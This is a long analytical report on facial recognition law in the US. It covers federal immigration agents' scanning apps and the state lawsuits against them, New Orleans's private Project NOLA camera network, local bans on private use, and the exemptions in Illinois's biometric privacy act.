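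A state can therefore forbid its own police to scan faces for ICE. In 2025 the Trump administration sued to overturn an Illinois law and Chicago and Cook County ordinances that limit cooperation with civil immigration enforcement. A federal judge dismissed the suit that July, according to *Trump administration sues Illinois over state law limiting federal immigration actions* (Moore, 2025). The judge reasoned that if the Constitution lets a state decline to help, declining cannot count as regulating or discriminating against the federal government.

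States can refuse to share data with federal agencies, as well as refuse to lend them officers. Since 2019 New York has generally refused to give immigration agencies its driver records without a judge's order or warrant. That can keep state license photos out of federal searches, but it does little to limit the app that immigration agents now carry, because the app relies mainly on photos the federal government already has.

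### Mobile Fortify

The app, Mobile Fortify, is for agents of ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol. The news site 404 Media revealed it in June 2025 from a leaked email to ICE's deportation staff. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Is Using New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* summarizes the DHS privacy document that explains how the app works.

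An agent photographs a person's face with a phone, and the app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check travelers at airports and borders against passport, visa and other travel photos. If the service finds no match, the agent can use the phone's camera to capture fingerprints, which the app compares with the government's largest biometric database. After a match, the agent sees biographical information and whether the person is under a deportation order.

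People cannot decline a scan. DHS keeps the photos and fingerprints for 15 years, including those of US citizens and those that match nothing. Airport face scans use the same matching service, but the rules are looser. Biometric Update's *CBP expands mobile facial recognition to local police through new app* (2025) notes that citizens entering the country can opt out of a face scan and have an officer inspect their documents instead.

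Illinois alleged in January 2026 that DHS had used the app more than 100,000 times nationwide. A few months later, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, an ICE official told a border security conference that the total had passed 200,000. That would average more than 500 scans a day over the app's first year. The figure comes secondhand from conference attendees and is not broken down by city or result.

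The case for the app is that a quick identification can end a stop. In one incident that Illinois described, agents handcuffed a Chicago resident, Jesus Gutierrez, who had told them he was a citizen but carried no identification. They put him in an unmarked car, scanned his face, confirmed his citizenship and let him go. But they detained him before they had checked anything, so the incident also supports the case against the app. Members of Congress have warned that agents have trusted the app over documents showing citizenship. 404 Media reports that the app has made mistakes, though nobody outside DHS can say how often. After agents had begun to use the app, DHS's own inventory listed an independent review and an appeal process as unfinished.

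### The app for local police

Section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets ICE sign agreements under which local officers do some immigration work under federal supervision. In the jail model, officers check people already in custody. In the task force model, they can question and arrest people for ICE during ordinary patrols. By September 2025, according to Biometric Update, ICE had trained 8,501 task force officers and was training more than 2,000 others.

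In November 2025, CBP put Mobile Identify, an app for local police working under federal authority, in Google's app store, and it disappeared soon afterward. A DHS privacy document that came to light in June 2026 describes what 404 Media believes is the same app under another name, the ICE Task Force Module. An officer photographs a person, and the app compares the face with more than 250 million DHS and State Department records. It then displays either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a code the officer can use to get more information from ICE. The officer has to go to ICE to learn who the person is, which Mobile Fortify shows federal agents directly.

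The local app collects much the same data and attaches the location to each photo. Biometric Update reports that DHS keeps the photo for 15 years whether or not it produces a match. People receive no notice that DHS is collecting it. According to the document, officers taking a picture will not know whether the person is a citizen.

Nobody outside DHS seems to know how many agencies have the app. The document gives a launch date of September 24, 2025, but also describes the project as still in development, and 404 Media could not establish whether the app had been rolled out. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) cites the launch date as a sign that police were already using it. DHS told NPR only that ICE wants its local partners to have the tools they need.

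The number of eligible agencies is uncertain. 404 Media counted 1,220 agencies in the 287(g) program, in 32 states and two territories, while NPR reported about 1,300 in the program's task force model alone. Some agencies have more than one agreement, so NPR may have counted agreements rather than agencies.

Few of these agencies are in places that restrict police facial recognition, because those places often refuse to cooperate on immigration enforcement too. California and Oregon forbid their police to join the program, which rules out the police of San Francisco, Berkeley and Portland. Austin is a partial exception, because Texas's Highway Patrol has joined and its troopers can stop people in the city. Austin's resolution covers only the city government, so it would not bind the troopers even without a federal agreement.

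Maine is a closer test because its facial recognition law covers every local officer in the state. Police in Wells signed a task force agreement in 2025, though Maine has since enacted limits on such cooperation. There is no public list of the officers who have the app, so there is no way to tell whether any of them has scanned a face where local law forbids it.

### Which law governs a deputized officer

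Under a 287(g) agreement, ICE directs a local officer's immigration work, and courts treat the officer as acting under federal authority when deciding liability and immunity in lawsuits over that work. But the officer remains a local employee, and the statute permits the work only "to the extent consistent with State and local law". On a plain reading, a deputized officer whose city bans facial recognition is still barred from scanning faces for ICE.

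ICE could argue that a ban obstructs a federal operation if it restricts an officer working under ICE's direction, but the argument looks weak because Congress wrote deference to local law into the program. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

A ban may still do little to protect the person scanned from deportation. Maine's bar on unlawfully obtained results applies in state courts, but the federal government brings deportation cases in immigration courts, which do not follow Maine's rules of evidence and seldom exclude even evidence that officers seized unconstitutionally. The deportation could go ahead even if the officer faced discipline in Maine.

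Federal task forces on terrorism, drugs and fugitives usually put local officers under more federal control than 287(g) does. The US Marshals Service, for example, swears in many local members of its task forces as special deputies, which gives them federal powers for that work. These officers have a stronger claim that a city's surveillance rules do not apply to them.

Some cities exempt officers on federal task forces from their own surveillance laws. San Diego's ordinance, which requires the city council to approve surveillance technology before departments use it, included such an exemption when the city adopted it in 2022. The exemption is practical because a city council can hardly review equipment that belongs to the FBI, but it also leaves the council without any account of what its own police use on those assignments. A city that objects can withdraw its officers, as San Francisco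 did from the FBI's terrorism task force in 2017 and Portland did in 2019.

### Illinois's suit against the scanning

Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration crackdown in the Chicago area, began in September 2025. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS over it on January 12, 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Files Lawsuit Against Trump Administration* (2026), the plaintiffs asked the court, among other things, to stop agents from scanning the biometric information of Illinois residents.

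Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* (2026) gives the fullest account of the biometric claims. Illinois argued that Congress had authorized DHS to collect biometrics from noncitizens only when they enter or leave the country, or after the government has begun a deportation case. With Mobile Fortify, agents scan people first and then decide whether they have grounds to hold them. The complaint described Border Patrol agents stopping two teenagers near a high school in Aurora. When one said he was a citizen but had no identification, an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?"

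The state also relied on its own constitution, which expressly protects residents against invasions of privacy. That was the weaker of its two claims, because a state constitution, like a state statute, cannot control federal agents. The claim based on limits set by Congress avoids this problem because a court would be holding a federal agency to federal law.

The court did not rule on the merits of either argument. On November 30, 2026, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring it. According to Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026), DHS had argued that the state and city faced no "real and immediate" threat of future harm on the day they sued. Ellis agreed, because the operation had largely died down by January and agents had shifted to Minnesota. She wrote that her ruling did not condone the agents' conduct.

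Illinois and Chicago may file a new complaint by February 1, 2027. Ellis advised them to limit it to "policies in which they have a direct interest" and that agents are actively enforcing at the time of filing (Miller 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). Face scanning may fit that description better than tear gas does, because agents can scan faces with a phone app without a large operation. But a scan harms the person scanned, and states generally cannot sue the federal government on their residents' behalf, so the state would have to show a harm of its own.

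### The federal suit against Illinois

An individual whom agents have scanned once must show that the agents are likely to scan them again before a court will order a stop. Damages are also difficult to win. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents for an unconstitutional search, but it has since all but stopped extending that right to new kinds of cases, and in 2022 it refused to do so in a case against a Border Patrol agent.

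The Illinois Bivens Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in December 2025, was an attempt to fill this gap. It lets people sue anyone who knowingly violates the US or Illinois constitution "while conducting civil immigration enforcement". The act does not mention facial recognition, but a resident could try to use it against an agent who scanned a face without grounds for suspicion. Verdict's *The Illinois Bivens Act* (2025), a legal commentary, supported the law as a worthwhile though imperfect experiment.

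The Justice Department sued Illinois on December 22, 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois*, the department argued that the act regulates federal officers directly by exposing them to damages for doing their jobs. It also argued that the act discriminates because it applies only to immigration enforcement and lets courts weigh practices such as wearing masks when setting punitive damages. The Justice Department (2025) added that the threat of ruinous liability would deter officers from enforcing the law. The suit also challenges a companion law that bars civil arrests in and within 1,000 feet of state courthouses.

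Illinois asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the government had sued the wrong people. Only private individuals can enforce the Bivens Act, so an order against the governor or attorney general would change nothing. Federal agents could raise their immunity as a defense when sued. The state also said that its laws only require the federal government to obey federal law.

That description is fair for suits under the US Constitution, but the act also covers violations of the Illinois Constitution, which may be stricter. Federal law already shields federal employees from most personal liability under state law for acts within the scope of their jobs, except for violations of the US Constitution. A claim that a face scan breached the state's privacy clause would therefore be especially vulnerable to challenge.

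Judge David Dugan refused to dismiss the suit on August 19, 2026. Law&Crime's *Trump-appointed judge denies state's attempt to rein in ICE* (2026) quotes his view that law enforcement cannot do its work while "discerning and weighing the effects of conflicting state law". Dugan decided only that the government had a plausible case, and he has not blocked either law, though Law&Crime took the ruling to mean that ICE would have more leeway. A federal judge in New York dismissed a similar challenge to that state's courthouse arrest law in November 2025, so the outcome is far from settled. The Justice Department must file its motion for judgment by December 14, 2026, and Dugan has scheduled a trial for January 2028 in case the written arguments do not settle the matter.

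### Whether local bans caused federal scanning

Federal immigration policy, rather than local bans, appears to have led federal agents to scan faces. San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, and Maine and Minneapolis restricted police use in 2021. Mobile Fortify appeared in 2025, after a change of administration. According to the Illinois complaint, by mid-February 2025 DHS had rescinded a 2023 directive that required bias testing of its facial recognition and let citizens opt out of some uses. WIRED reported, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, that DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralized privacy reviews. These changes applied nationwide, regardless of local rules.

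The locations of reported scans are also evidence against displacement. The most detailed allegations of federal face scanning come from the Chicago area, and Chicago had not banned its police from using the technology. Agents also appear to have scanned faces in places with restrictions. Residents of Minnesota and Maine who were observing ICE told NPR that agents photographed them and often knew their names. But Democratic-led places that restrict facial recognition also tend to limit cooperation with immigration enforcement, and that lack of cooperation made several of them targets for federal operations. Scans there are therefore weak evidence of displacement.

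The purpose of the scans differs too. San Francisco's police wanted names for robbery and stabbing suspects, while ICE's agents want to know whether a person can be deported. A city without a ban would not normally check that, so the federal scans do not replace searches that a ban prevented. Displacement explains the plan for the Task Force Module even less well, because DHS would give the app to agencies that had chosen to work with ICE. In Illinois the influence ran the other way, from a federal operation in September to a state law in December.

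Limits on immigration cooperation are a more plausible cause of displacement. If local jails will not hold people for ICE, agents may have to find them on the street, where they need a way to identify strangers. The US attorney who joined in announcing the suit against Illinois argued similarly that courthouse arrests are necessary only because the state's jails and prisons refuse ICE's requests to hold people. But Illinois has restricted such cooperation since 2017, and Moore reports that agents largely stayed away from its courthouses until the past year. The state's refusal may have affected where agents made arrests once federal policy called for many more of them, but it does not explain why the policy changed.

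DHS probably has the data to test this theory. According to the privacy document for the local app, each photo carries a location. If DHS recorded federal agents' scans the same way, it could compare scans per arrest in states that hold people for ICE and states that refuse. A higher rate in the states that refuse, after adjusting for the size of federal operations in each place, would support the theory. DHS has not published such a count.

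Only Congress or the federal courts can close this carve-out for federal agents. Six Democratic lawmakers have proposed a bill that would restrict Mobile Fortify and abolish the version for local police. States can restrict their own officers without Congress, either by forbidding police to sign 287(g) agreements, as California has done, or by passing a facial recognition law that expressly covers officers working under one.

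## Private cameras and shops where only government use is banned

Many cities could extend their bans to private operators, though not to federal agents, but few have done so. San Francisco's ban applies only to city departments, so a hotel there may point a facial recognition camera at its own entrance, on a street where the police may not use one. Councils have practical reasons to regulate only their own staff, whom they can instruct directly. Enforcing a rule on businesses takes inspectors or lawsuits, and such a rule attracts lobbying, as Portland's did.

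The gap matters most when the private operator gives its results to the police. This happened in New Orleans, the first American city known to have a live facial recognition network, which compares every passing face with a watch list.

### New Orleans: the 2020 ban and the 2022 rules

The New Orleans council voted 6 to 1 to ban facial recognition in December 2020. A month earlier, the local news site The Lens had revealed that police were getting face searches from the State Police and the FBI, despite years of denials. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, officials could no longer use the technology or information derived from it. They could still use evidence from it if the city and its officials had not produced it, requested it or known that someone was producing it. The condition about knowledge made this exception narrower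 than Boston's, because officers who knew how a regular supplier got its names could not rely on the exception.

On July 21, 2022, during a rise in homicides, the council voted to let police request facial recognition searches in violent crime cases. Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reported a 4 to 2 vote. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported 5 to 2, but also noted that one of the seven members was absent, which fits a 4 to 2 vote.

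Two weeks later the council added safeguards. The draft required a judge to approve each request, but the criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, and the council dropped the requirement. The final version required quarterly reports to the council and barred searches in abortion cases. Officers had to send a still image to the fusion center at State Police headquarters in Baton Rouge, which returned a match only if two examiners agreed. The rules did not allow police to use facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool".

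### Project NOLA's alerts

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. Homes, bars, hotels and churches host its cameras, and the video goes to a control room on the University of New Orleans campus. About 200 of its more than 5,000 cameras can match faces. They scan for roughly 250 people on "hot lists", according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an NPR report. Government agencies are seeking some of them, and Lagarde adds others he believes are involved in serious crime.

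The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reported that when a camera on the network found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The city had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing. The system had played a role in dozens of arrests since early 2023, including the arrests of at least four people who faced only nonviolent charges. The department left all of these cases out of its reports to the council, and most of the police reports the Post examined did not mention facial recognition.

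In one case, a detective investigating a snatched phone sent Lagarde still images from the city's own cameras. Lagarde searched by clothing for better footage, ran facial recognition on the man and gave the detective a possible name. The detective checked the name against photos on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde then added the man to the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter, where police arrested him.

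Jason Williams, who had championed the 2020 ban as a council member and was now district attorney, compared Lagarde's tips to those of a neighbor looking out of her window. The comparison fits an unprompted call about a crime in progress, but not the phone case, in which the detective asked for help and supplied the pictures.

### The pause and the failed ordinance

On April 8, 2025, while the Post was requesting records, Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn off the automated alerts until she was sure they were lawful. Lagarde said his staff still passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email.

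Kirkpatrick favored the technology and wanted the city to run its own live system. A police official, David Barnes, drafted an ordinance that would have let officers use "facial surveillance" to find wanted or missing people. Barnes said Project NOLA would need a formal data-sharing agreement to resume its alerts, according to The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025). Council member Oliver Thomas withdrew the draft in August 2025, before it reached a vote, and his mayoral campaign later cited the need to study its effects and a new state law on federal immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

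In another dispute that autumn, Project NOLA cut off officers' remote access to its cameras after video of a homicide reached a television company. It restored access after Lagarde met Kirkpatrick on November 4, but Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that live facial recognition alerts remained off.

In November 2025, seven months into the pause, officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects to locate. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an analysis for the ACLU, describes emails showing these requests, obtained by the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. He also found that the department had never ordered officers to stop. The emails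 are good evidence that requests continued, but they do not show that the automated alerts had resumed.

The city's rules do not bind the State Police, who run the searches those rules allow and also receive Project NOLA's matches. Lagarde told Axios in September 2025 that he was still sending face matches to the State Police and to federal agencies. In December he told NPR that he also ran searches for them, and that he sent city police "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were seeking. New Orleans police could therefore lose the alerts while state troopers on the same street still received them.

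The 2022 rules appear to remain in force in late 2026. An undated draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* policy would let officers use the technology to locate people and would allow outside operators only under a written agreement, but there is no sign that the department has adopted it. Mayor Helena Moreno co-sponsored the 2022 safeguards, and on August 31, 2026, the city under her leadership declined to apply for a federal grant program that pays for police technology. Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* that the money was tied to cooperation on deportations. The decision does not affect Project NOLA, which doesn't depend on city money.

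### Whether the ban fed the network

The network existed before the ban. It grew from about 1,500 cameras in 2015 to more than 5,000 by 2025, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The Lens counted 4,000 in August 2022. Based on these round figures, the network grew by roughly 350 cameras a year both before and after mid-2022, so the rules do not seem to have changed its growth rate.

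Face matching began later, in 2022 according to Lagarde, or in early 2023 according to the Post, after an $87,000 bequest paid for new cameras. By then the council was loosening its ban or had already done so. Project NOLA also earns fees from towns as far away as Colorado, so it did not need a ban in New Orleans to find customers. San Francisco, Boston and Austin have also banned government use, but no such network is known there, which suggests that a ban alone is not enough to produce one.

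How officers used the network is better evidence of displacement. Investigators complained that the State Police process was slow and often found no match, according to a 2023 audit cited by the Post. City records show one arrest from that process since October 2022, while Project NOLA claimed at least 34 since early 2023. Barnes said Lagarde sometimes overstated the technology's part, and nobody can check Project NOLA's figure. Still, in the phone case, a private group gave a detective an identification that city rules reserved for state examiners. If the detective would otherwise have sent the photo to Baton Rouge, that search moved because the lawful route had more conditions.

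The live alerts may have replaced a system the city would have built itself, since Kirkpatrick wanted one and the ordinance stood in the way. They did not replace anything the State Police offered. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that, without a clearer prohibition, "we've defaulted to a private model." Fear that state or federal agencies would take over a city-run system also stalled the idea.

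A federal restriction on equipment may have left a similar gap. The Post found that several of Project NOLA's cameras looked nearly identical to models from Dahua, a Chinese manufacturer, and that the app officers used was Dahua's. Lagarde would not name his supplier. Congress has barred federal agencies from buying Dahua products and recipients of federal funds from spending those funds on them, but a nonprofit can still buy them with donations.

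### Three places that restrict private use

A few governments do restrict private operators. Illinois makes businesses get written consent, while Portland, New York City and Erie County, which includes Buffalo, each take a different approach.

| Place | What the rule does | Main exemptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, Oregon, since 2021 | Bans private use of facial recognition in places open to the public | Homes and private clubs; uses that another law requires; unlocking one's own devices; face detection in social media apps | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater |
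| New York City, since 2021 | Makes shops, restaurants and entertainment venues post a sign if they collect biometric data, and bans selling it | Government agencies; banks, from the sign rule; video that no software analyzes, if the business shares it only with police | Customers can sue for $500 to $5,000 per violation, but must give 30 days' notice over a missing sign |
| Erie County, New York, since June 2026 | Bans businesses from collecting, using, keeping or selling biometric data in most commercial settings | Government agencies | Fines of up to $5,000 a day |

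The clearest response to Portland's ordinance is Amazon's decision not to offer face recognition on Ring doorbells there. Most doorbells are on private homes, which the ordinance does not cover, so Amazon went further than the city required. It may have found excluding the whole city simpler than separating homes from shops. Nobody appears to have counted how many Portland shops used the technology before the ban or how many switched it off.

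New York City's rule led to disclosure but not removal. In January 2026, signs at a Manhattan Wegmans supermarket told customers that it collected data on their faces, eyes and voices. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reported that the signs also mentioned sharing the data, but Wegmans said in February that it shared none with third parties. The broad wording of the city's standard sign may explain the difference.

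The rule also did not stop Madison Square Garden from using facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit over the practice because the city bans trading in biometric data but does not ban using it to exclude someone.

Council member Shahana Hanif's bill would ban the technology in businesses open to the public, and a separate bill would ban it in residential buildings. Both were pending in August 2026. Hanif's had 26 supporters among 51 members, enough to pass but eight short of overriding a mayor's veto. Neither bill covers the city's police, who made more than 22,000 facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's campaign page *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*.

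The New York City signs led indirectly to Erie County's ban. Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026) reports that a Buffalo news organization asked Wegmans whether its local stores also used facial recognition and got no answer. Lawrence Dupre, a county legislator, first proposed a disclosure rule like New York City's. He then decided that such a rule would do little more than give stores permission to use the technology, and proposed a ban instead.

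Wegmans has confirmed using the technology in "a small fraction" of its stores but has not said which ones. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the ban ended its use in Erie County, prevented it or had no effect.

Shops can't move a restricted search elsewhere as easily as police can. A detective can email a photo to another agency, but a shop's system is useful only if it recognizes someone at that shop's door. A ban that covers the shop is therefore likely to end the use there, although shoplifters might then choose that shop over one in the next county that still uses such a system.

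### Theft, wrongful exclusion and oversight

The supermarket chain Fairway defends its system by arguing that shoplifters often reoffend and raise prices for everyone. Facial recognition suits repeat theft fairly well, because a shop with video of the first theft already has the picture it needs to recognize the thief. Tim Blake, who hosts a Project NOLA camera at his French Quarter bar, told the Post that the network "would not exist if the government had done its job." Lagarde argues that private control is safer than public control because hosts can unplug their cameras if they stop trusting him.

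But the people the cameras scan cannot unplug them. A visitor on Bourbon Street told NPR that a city, unlike a nonprofit, can at least say that voters chose it for the job. Wollenweber told the ACLU that nobody audits Project NOLA's watch list, and that its staff had added people they found on social media who seemed to be associates of an arrested gang member. Public records laws do not apply to the group as they do to a police department. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, told the Post that Lagarde does not have to hand over information about matches that could be critical in court. Even Kirkpatrick has said that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise."

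In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches and that employees had followed, searched or ejected innocent customers. Someone wrongly excluded from a shop may not know why, and in most places has no right to see the shop's watchlist or appeal.

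### When a private operator counts as the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains only governments. In 1921 the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen. But a private search counts as a government search when the searcher acts as the government's instrument or agent. Federal appeals courts commonly ask whether officials knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had separate aims. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated private railroads' drug tests as government searches even where federal rules allowed but did not require them, because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results.

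A shop that scans for shoplifters and calls the police when it finds one mostly serves its own interests and would seldom meet this test. Project NOLA comes closer because it exists to help catch criminals and, according to Stanley, the police let it put cameras on city property. But the city neither pays it nor has a contract with it, and Lagarde controls the watch list.

A court would more easily find that Lagarde acted for the police when he searched for a face at a detective's request than when he sent an unprompted tip about someone on his own list. No court appears to have ruled on the group's status.

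A defendant would also have to show that the scanning was a search, and courts have generally let police watch public streets without a warrant. But the Supreme Court has grown warier of prolonged tracking, and in 2018 it required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records. Project NOLA's 30 days of searchable video somewhat resemble those records.

The nearest precedent may be *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Donors paid for a private company to photograph Baltimore from planes, and police used the images to follow people to and from crime scenes. A federal appeals court, whose rulings do not bind courts in Louisiana, held that the program was probably unconstitutional. The company had a contract with Baltimore, so it could not plausibly claim to be an independent tipster. The data-sharing agreement that Barnes wanted in New Orleans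 would have given the council reports on Project NOLA's searches, but it would also have made it easier for a defendant to argue that the group was working for the police.

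## Whom the Illinois biometric privacy law exempts

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers private businesses, which most city bans leave out, but not government. A Chicago shop therefore needs written consent before it scans a customer's face, but the Chicago police do not. The act also exempts several kinds of private operator, and companies sued under it often argue that they qualify.

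### What the act requires

When the Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) in 2008, companies were testing fingerprint payment at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. One of them, Pay By Touch, had recently gone bankrupt, and its customers did not know who would end up with their fingerprints. Lawmakers reasoned in the act's findings that a person can change a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

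The act defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also protects information based on an identifier when a company uses that information to identify someone. Photographs, signatures, descriptions of tattoos or hair color, and medical images such as X-rays do not count as identifiers. But federal courts have held, in *Rivera v. Google* (2017) and later cases, that the measurements software takes from a face in a photo can fall within the act.

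Before collecting an identifier, a private entity must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and must get a written release. An electronic signature is enough, and an employer may make signing a condition of the job. The entity must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the entity, whichever comes first. The entity may not sell the data, even with consent. It may share the data only with consent, to complete a financial transaction the person asked for, or when a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.

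These duties are fairly light for a company that knows about them. A warehouse can put the notice and the release in the forms new employees sign, and no regulator has to approve its fingerprint clock. An exemption saves such a company some paperwork but mainly protects it from lawsuits.

### Rosenbach and the right to sue

Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce. Illinois's BIPA lets "any person aggrieved" by a violation sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or their actual losses if those are greater. Winners can also recover their legal fees. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that a person can now recover only once for repeated scans, even in suits pending when the legislature made that change.

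The leading case on the right to sue began in 2014, when Six Flags, an amusement park company, took the thumbprint of 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach for a season pass during a school trip. His mother, Stacy, sued because nobody had given her written notice or asked for her consent. She did not claim that the print had leaked or that the family had lost money, and an appellate court held that a person who had suffered no actual harm was not "aggrieved" under the law.

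In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously ruled that people can sue under the state's biometric privacy act without first suffering a harm such as identity theft. The justices reasoned that the act gives people control over their biometric data, and that a company takes this control away when it skips the consent step. They added that making people wait for such harm before suing would defeat the act's purpose of preventing it.

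The ruling made class actions much easier to bring. Lawyers had to show only that a company had used a scanner without a signed release, not what had happened to each fingerprint, and the same form was usually missing for every employee or customer. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court also gave plaintiffs five years to sue. BIPA became the most litigated biometric law in the country. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) puts the settlements paid by Meta, Google and TikTok alone at more than $800 million.

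Federal courts are stricter than state courts about who may sue. Under *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), people can sue in federal court over missing consent, but they must bring a claim in state court if it merely objects to an unpublished retention schedule.

### Government bodies

BIPA's duties apply to a "private entity", a term that "does not include a State or local government agency". The term also excludes Illinois courts, their clerks and their judges. Police departments, public universities and city transit agencies can therefore scan faces or fingerprints without following the act.

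Legislators chose to exempt public bodies. An earlier Senate version of the bill, available on the Illinois General Assembly's website, required "a public agency or private entity" to publish a retention policy, and it counted school districts and all units of local government as public agencies. The enacted version dropped public agencies. A separate Illinois law requires schools to get a parent's written permission before collecting a pupil's biometric data, but BIPA gives adults no similar protection from public bodies.

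The definition does not mention federal agencies. That hardly matters, because Illinois could not make ICE or the FBI follow its consent rules anyway.

### Banks, universities and their vendors

The act does not apply "in any manner" to a financial institution, or an affiliate of one, that is subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law. Title V requires financial firms to explain how they share customers' personal information, let customers opt out of some sharing, and keep the data secure. The exemption spares banks from following two privacy laws at once, but the federal law does not require a bank to get consent before taking a voiceprint, and customers cannot sue under it.

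The federal definition of a financial institution includes any institution whose business is lending, insuring, dealing in securities or one of many related activities. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy rule treats a college as a financial institution if it lends significantly to consumers, as many do through student loans.

The exemption mattered when universities moved exams online during the pandemic and bought software that checks a student's face through a webcam. Students sued several of them under BIPA. In *Doe v. Northwestern University* (2022), a federal judge in Chicago cited the commission's rule and public documents on Northwestern's lending, and held the university exempt. Federal courts reached the same result that year for Bradley University in Peoria and, in *Powell v. DePaul University*, for DePaul in Chicago, both of which used Respondus Monitor. Students also sued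 the software's maker, Respondus, and a federal judge let their claims go ahead, so the exemption protected the universities that required the scans but not, in that case, the company that supplied the software.

Vendors to banks and brokers have had more success claiming an exemption. In *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, considered a suit by Illinois residents who had phoned John Hancock, a financial services company, about their retirement accounts. John Hancock routed the calls through Amazon's call-center service, and another company, Pindrop Security, sometimes checked callers' voiceprints. The callers said nobody had asked for their consent.

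The court held on May 12, 2026, that Pindrop was exempt, although it is a technology company. The judges followed a chain of definitions from BIPA to Gramm-Leach-Bliley, then to a banking statute, and finally to a Federal Reserve regulation that lists activities closely related to banking. The list includes "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions", which is Pindrop's business.

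The court's reasoning has two weak points. BIPA exempts an institution that is "subject to" Title V, but the court never separately asked which of Title V's privacy rules Pindrop has to follow. The regulation also covers *nonfinancial* transactions, so on a literal reading a company that checked identities for a gym could claim to be a financial institution.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled out part of that reading in August. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, had hired Nuance Communications to recognize customers by voice over the phone, and a customer, Norma Cisneros, sued Nuance. Judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion adopted the Third Circuit's reasoning but held Nuance exempt only "to the extent that" it authenticates Schwab's customers in financial transactions (LAW.co, *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc*, 2026). He added that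 a ruling for Cisneros would have had the unattractive result of putting two federal appeals courts in conflict over Illinois law.

Neither decision binds the Illinois courts, which could read the exemption more narrowly. A federal judge had done so in *Stauffer v. Innovative Heights* (2020), as Lopez and Hasan recount. An employee sued over a fingerprint system that a software company, Pathfinder, ran for her employer. Pathfinder sought dismissal on the ground that it was a financial institution, but it described itself as a leader in entertainment software, and the judge refused.

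### Health care

BIPA's definition of a biometric identifier excludes health data. It leaves out "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" and "information collected, used, or stored for health care treatment, payment, or operations" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996.

The Illinois Supreme Court interpreted the HIPAA clause in *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023). Nurses at several hospitals had to scan a fingerprint to open medication cabinets, and they argued that the exclusion protected only patients' information. The court disagreed, holding that a nurse's fingerprint is outside the act if the hospital uses it for treatment, payment or operations as HIPAA defines them. Giving out medication counts as treatment. The justices said they were not excluding all health workers' biometrics, so it is less clear whether the exclusion covers a clock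 that only records when hospital staff arrive.

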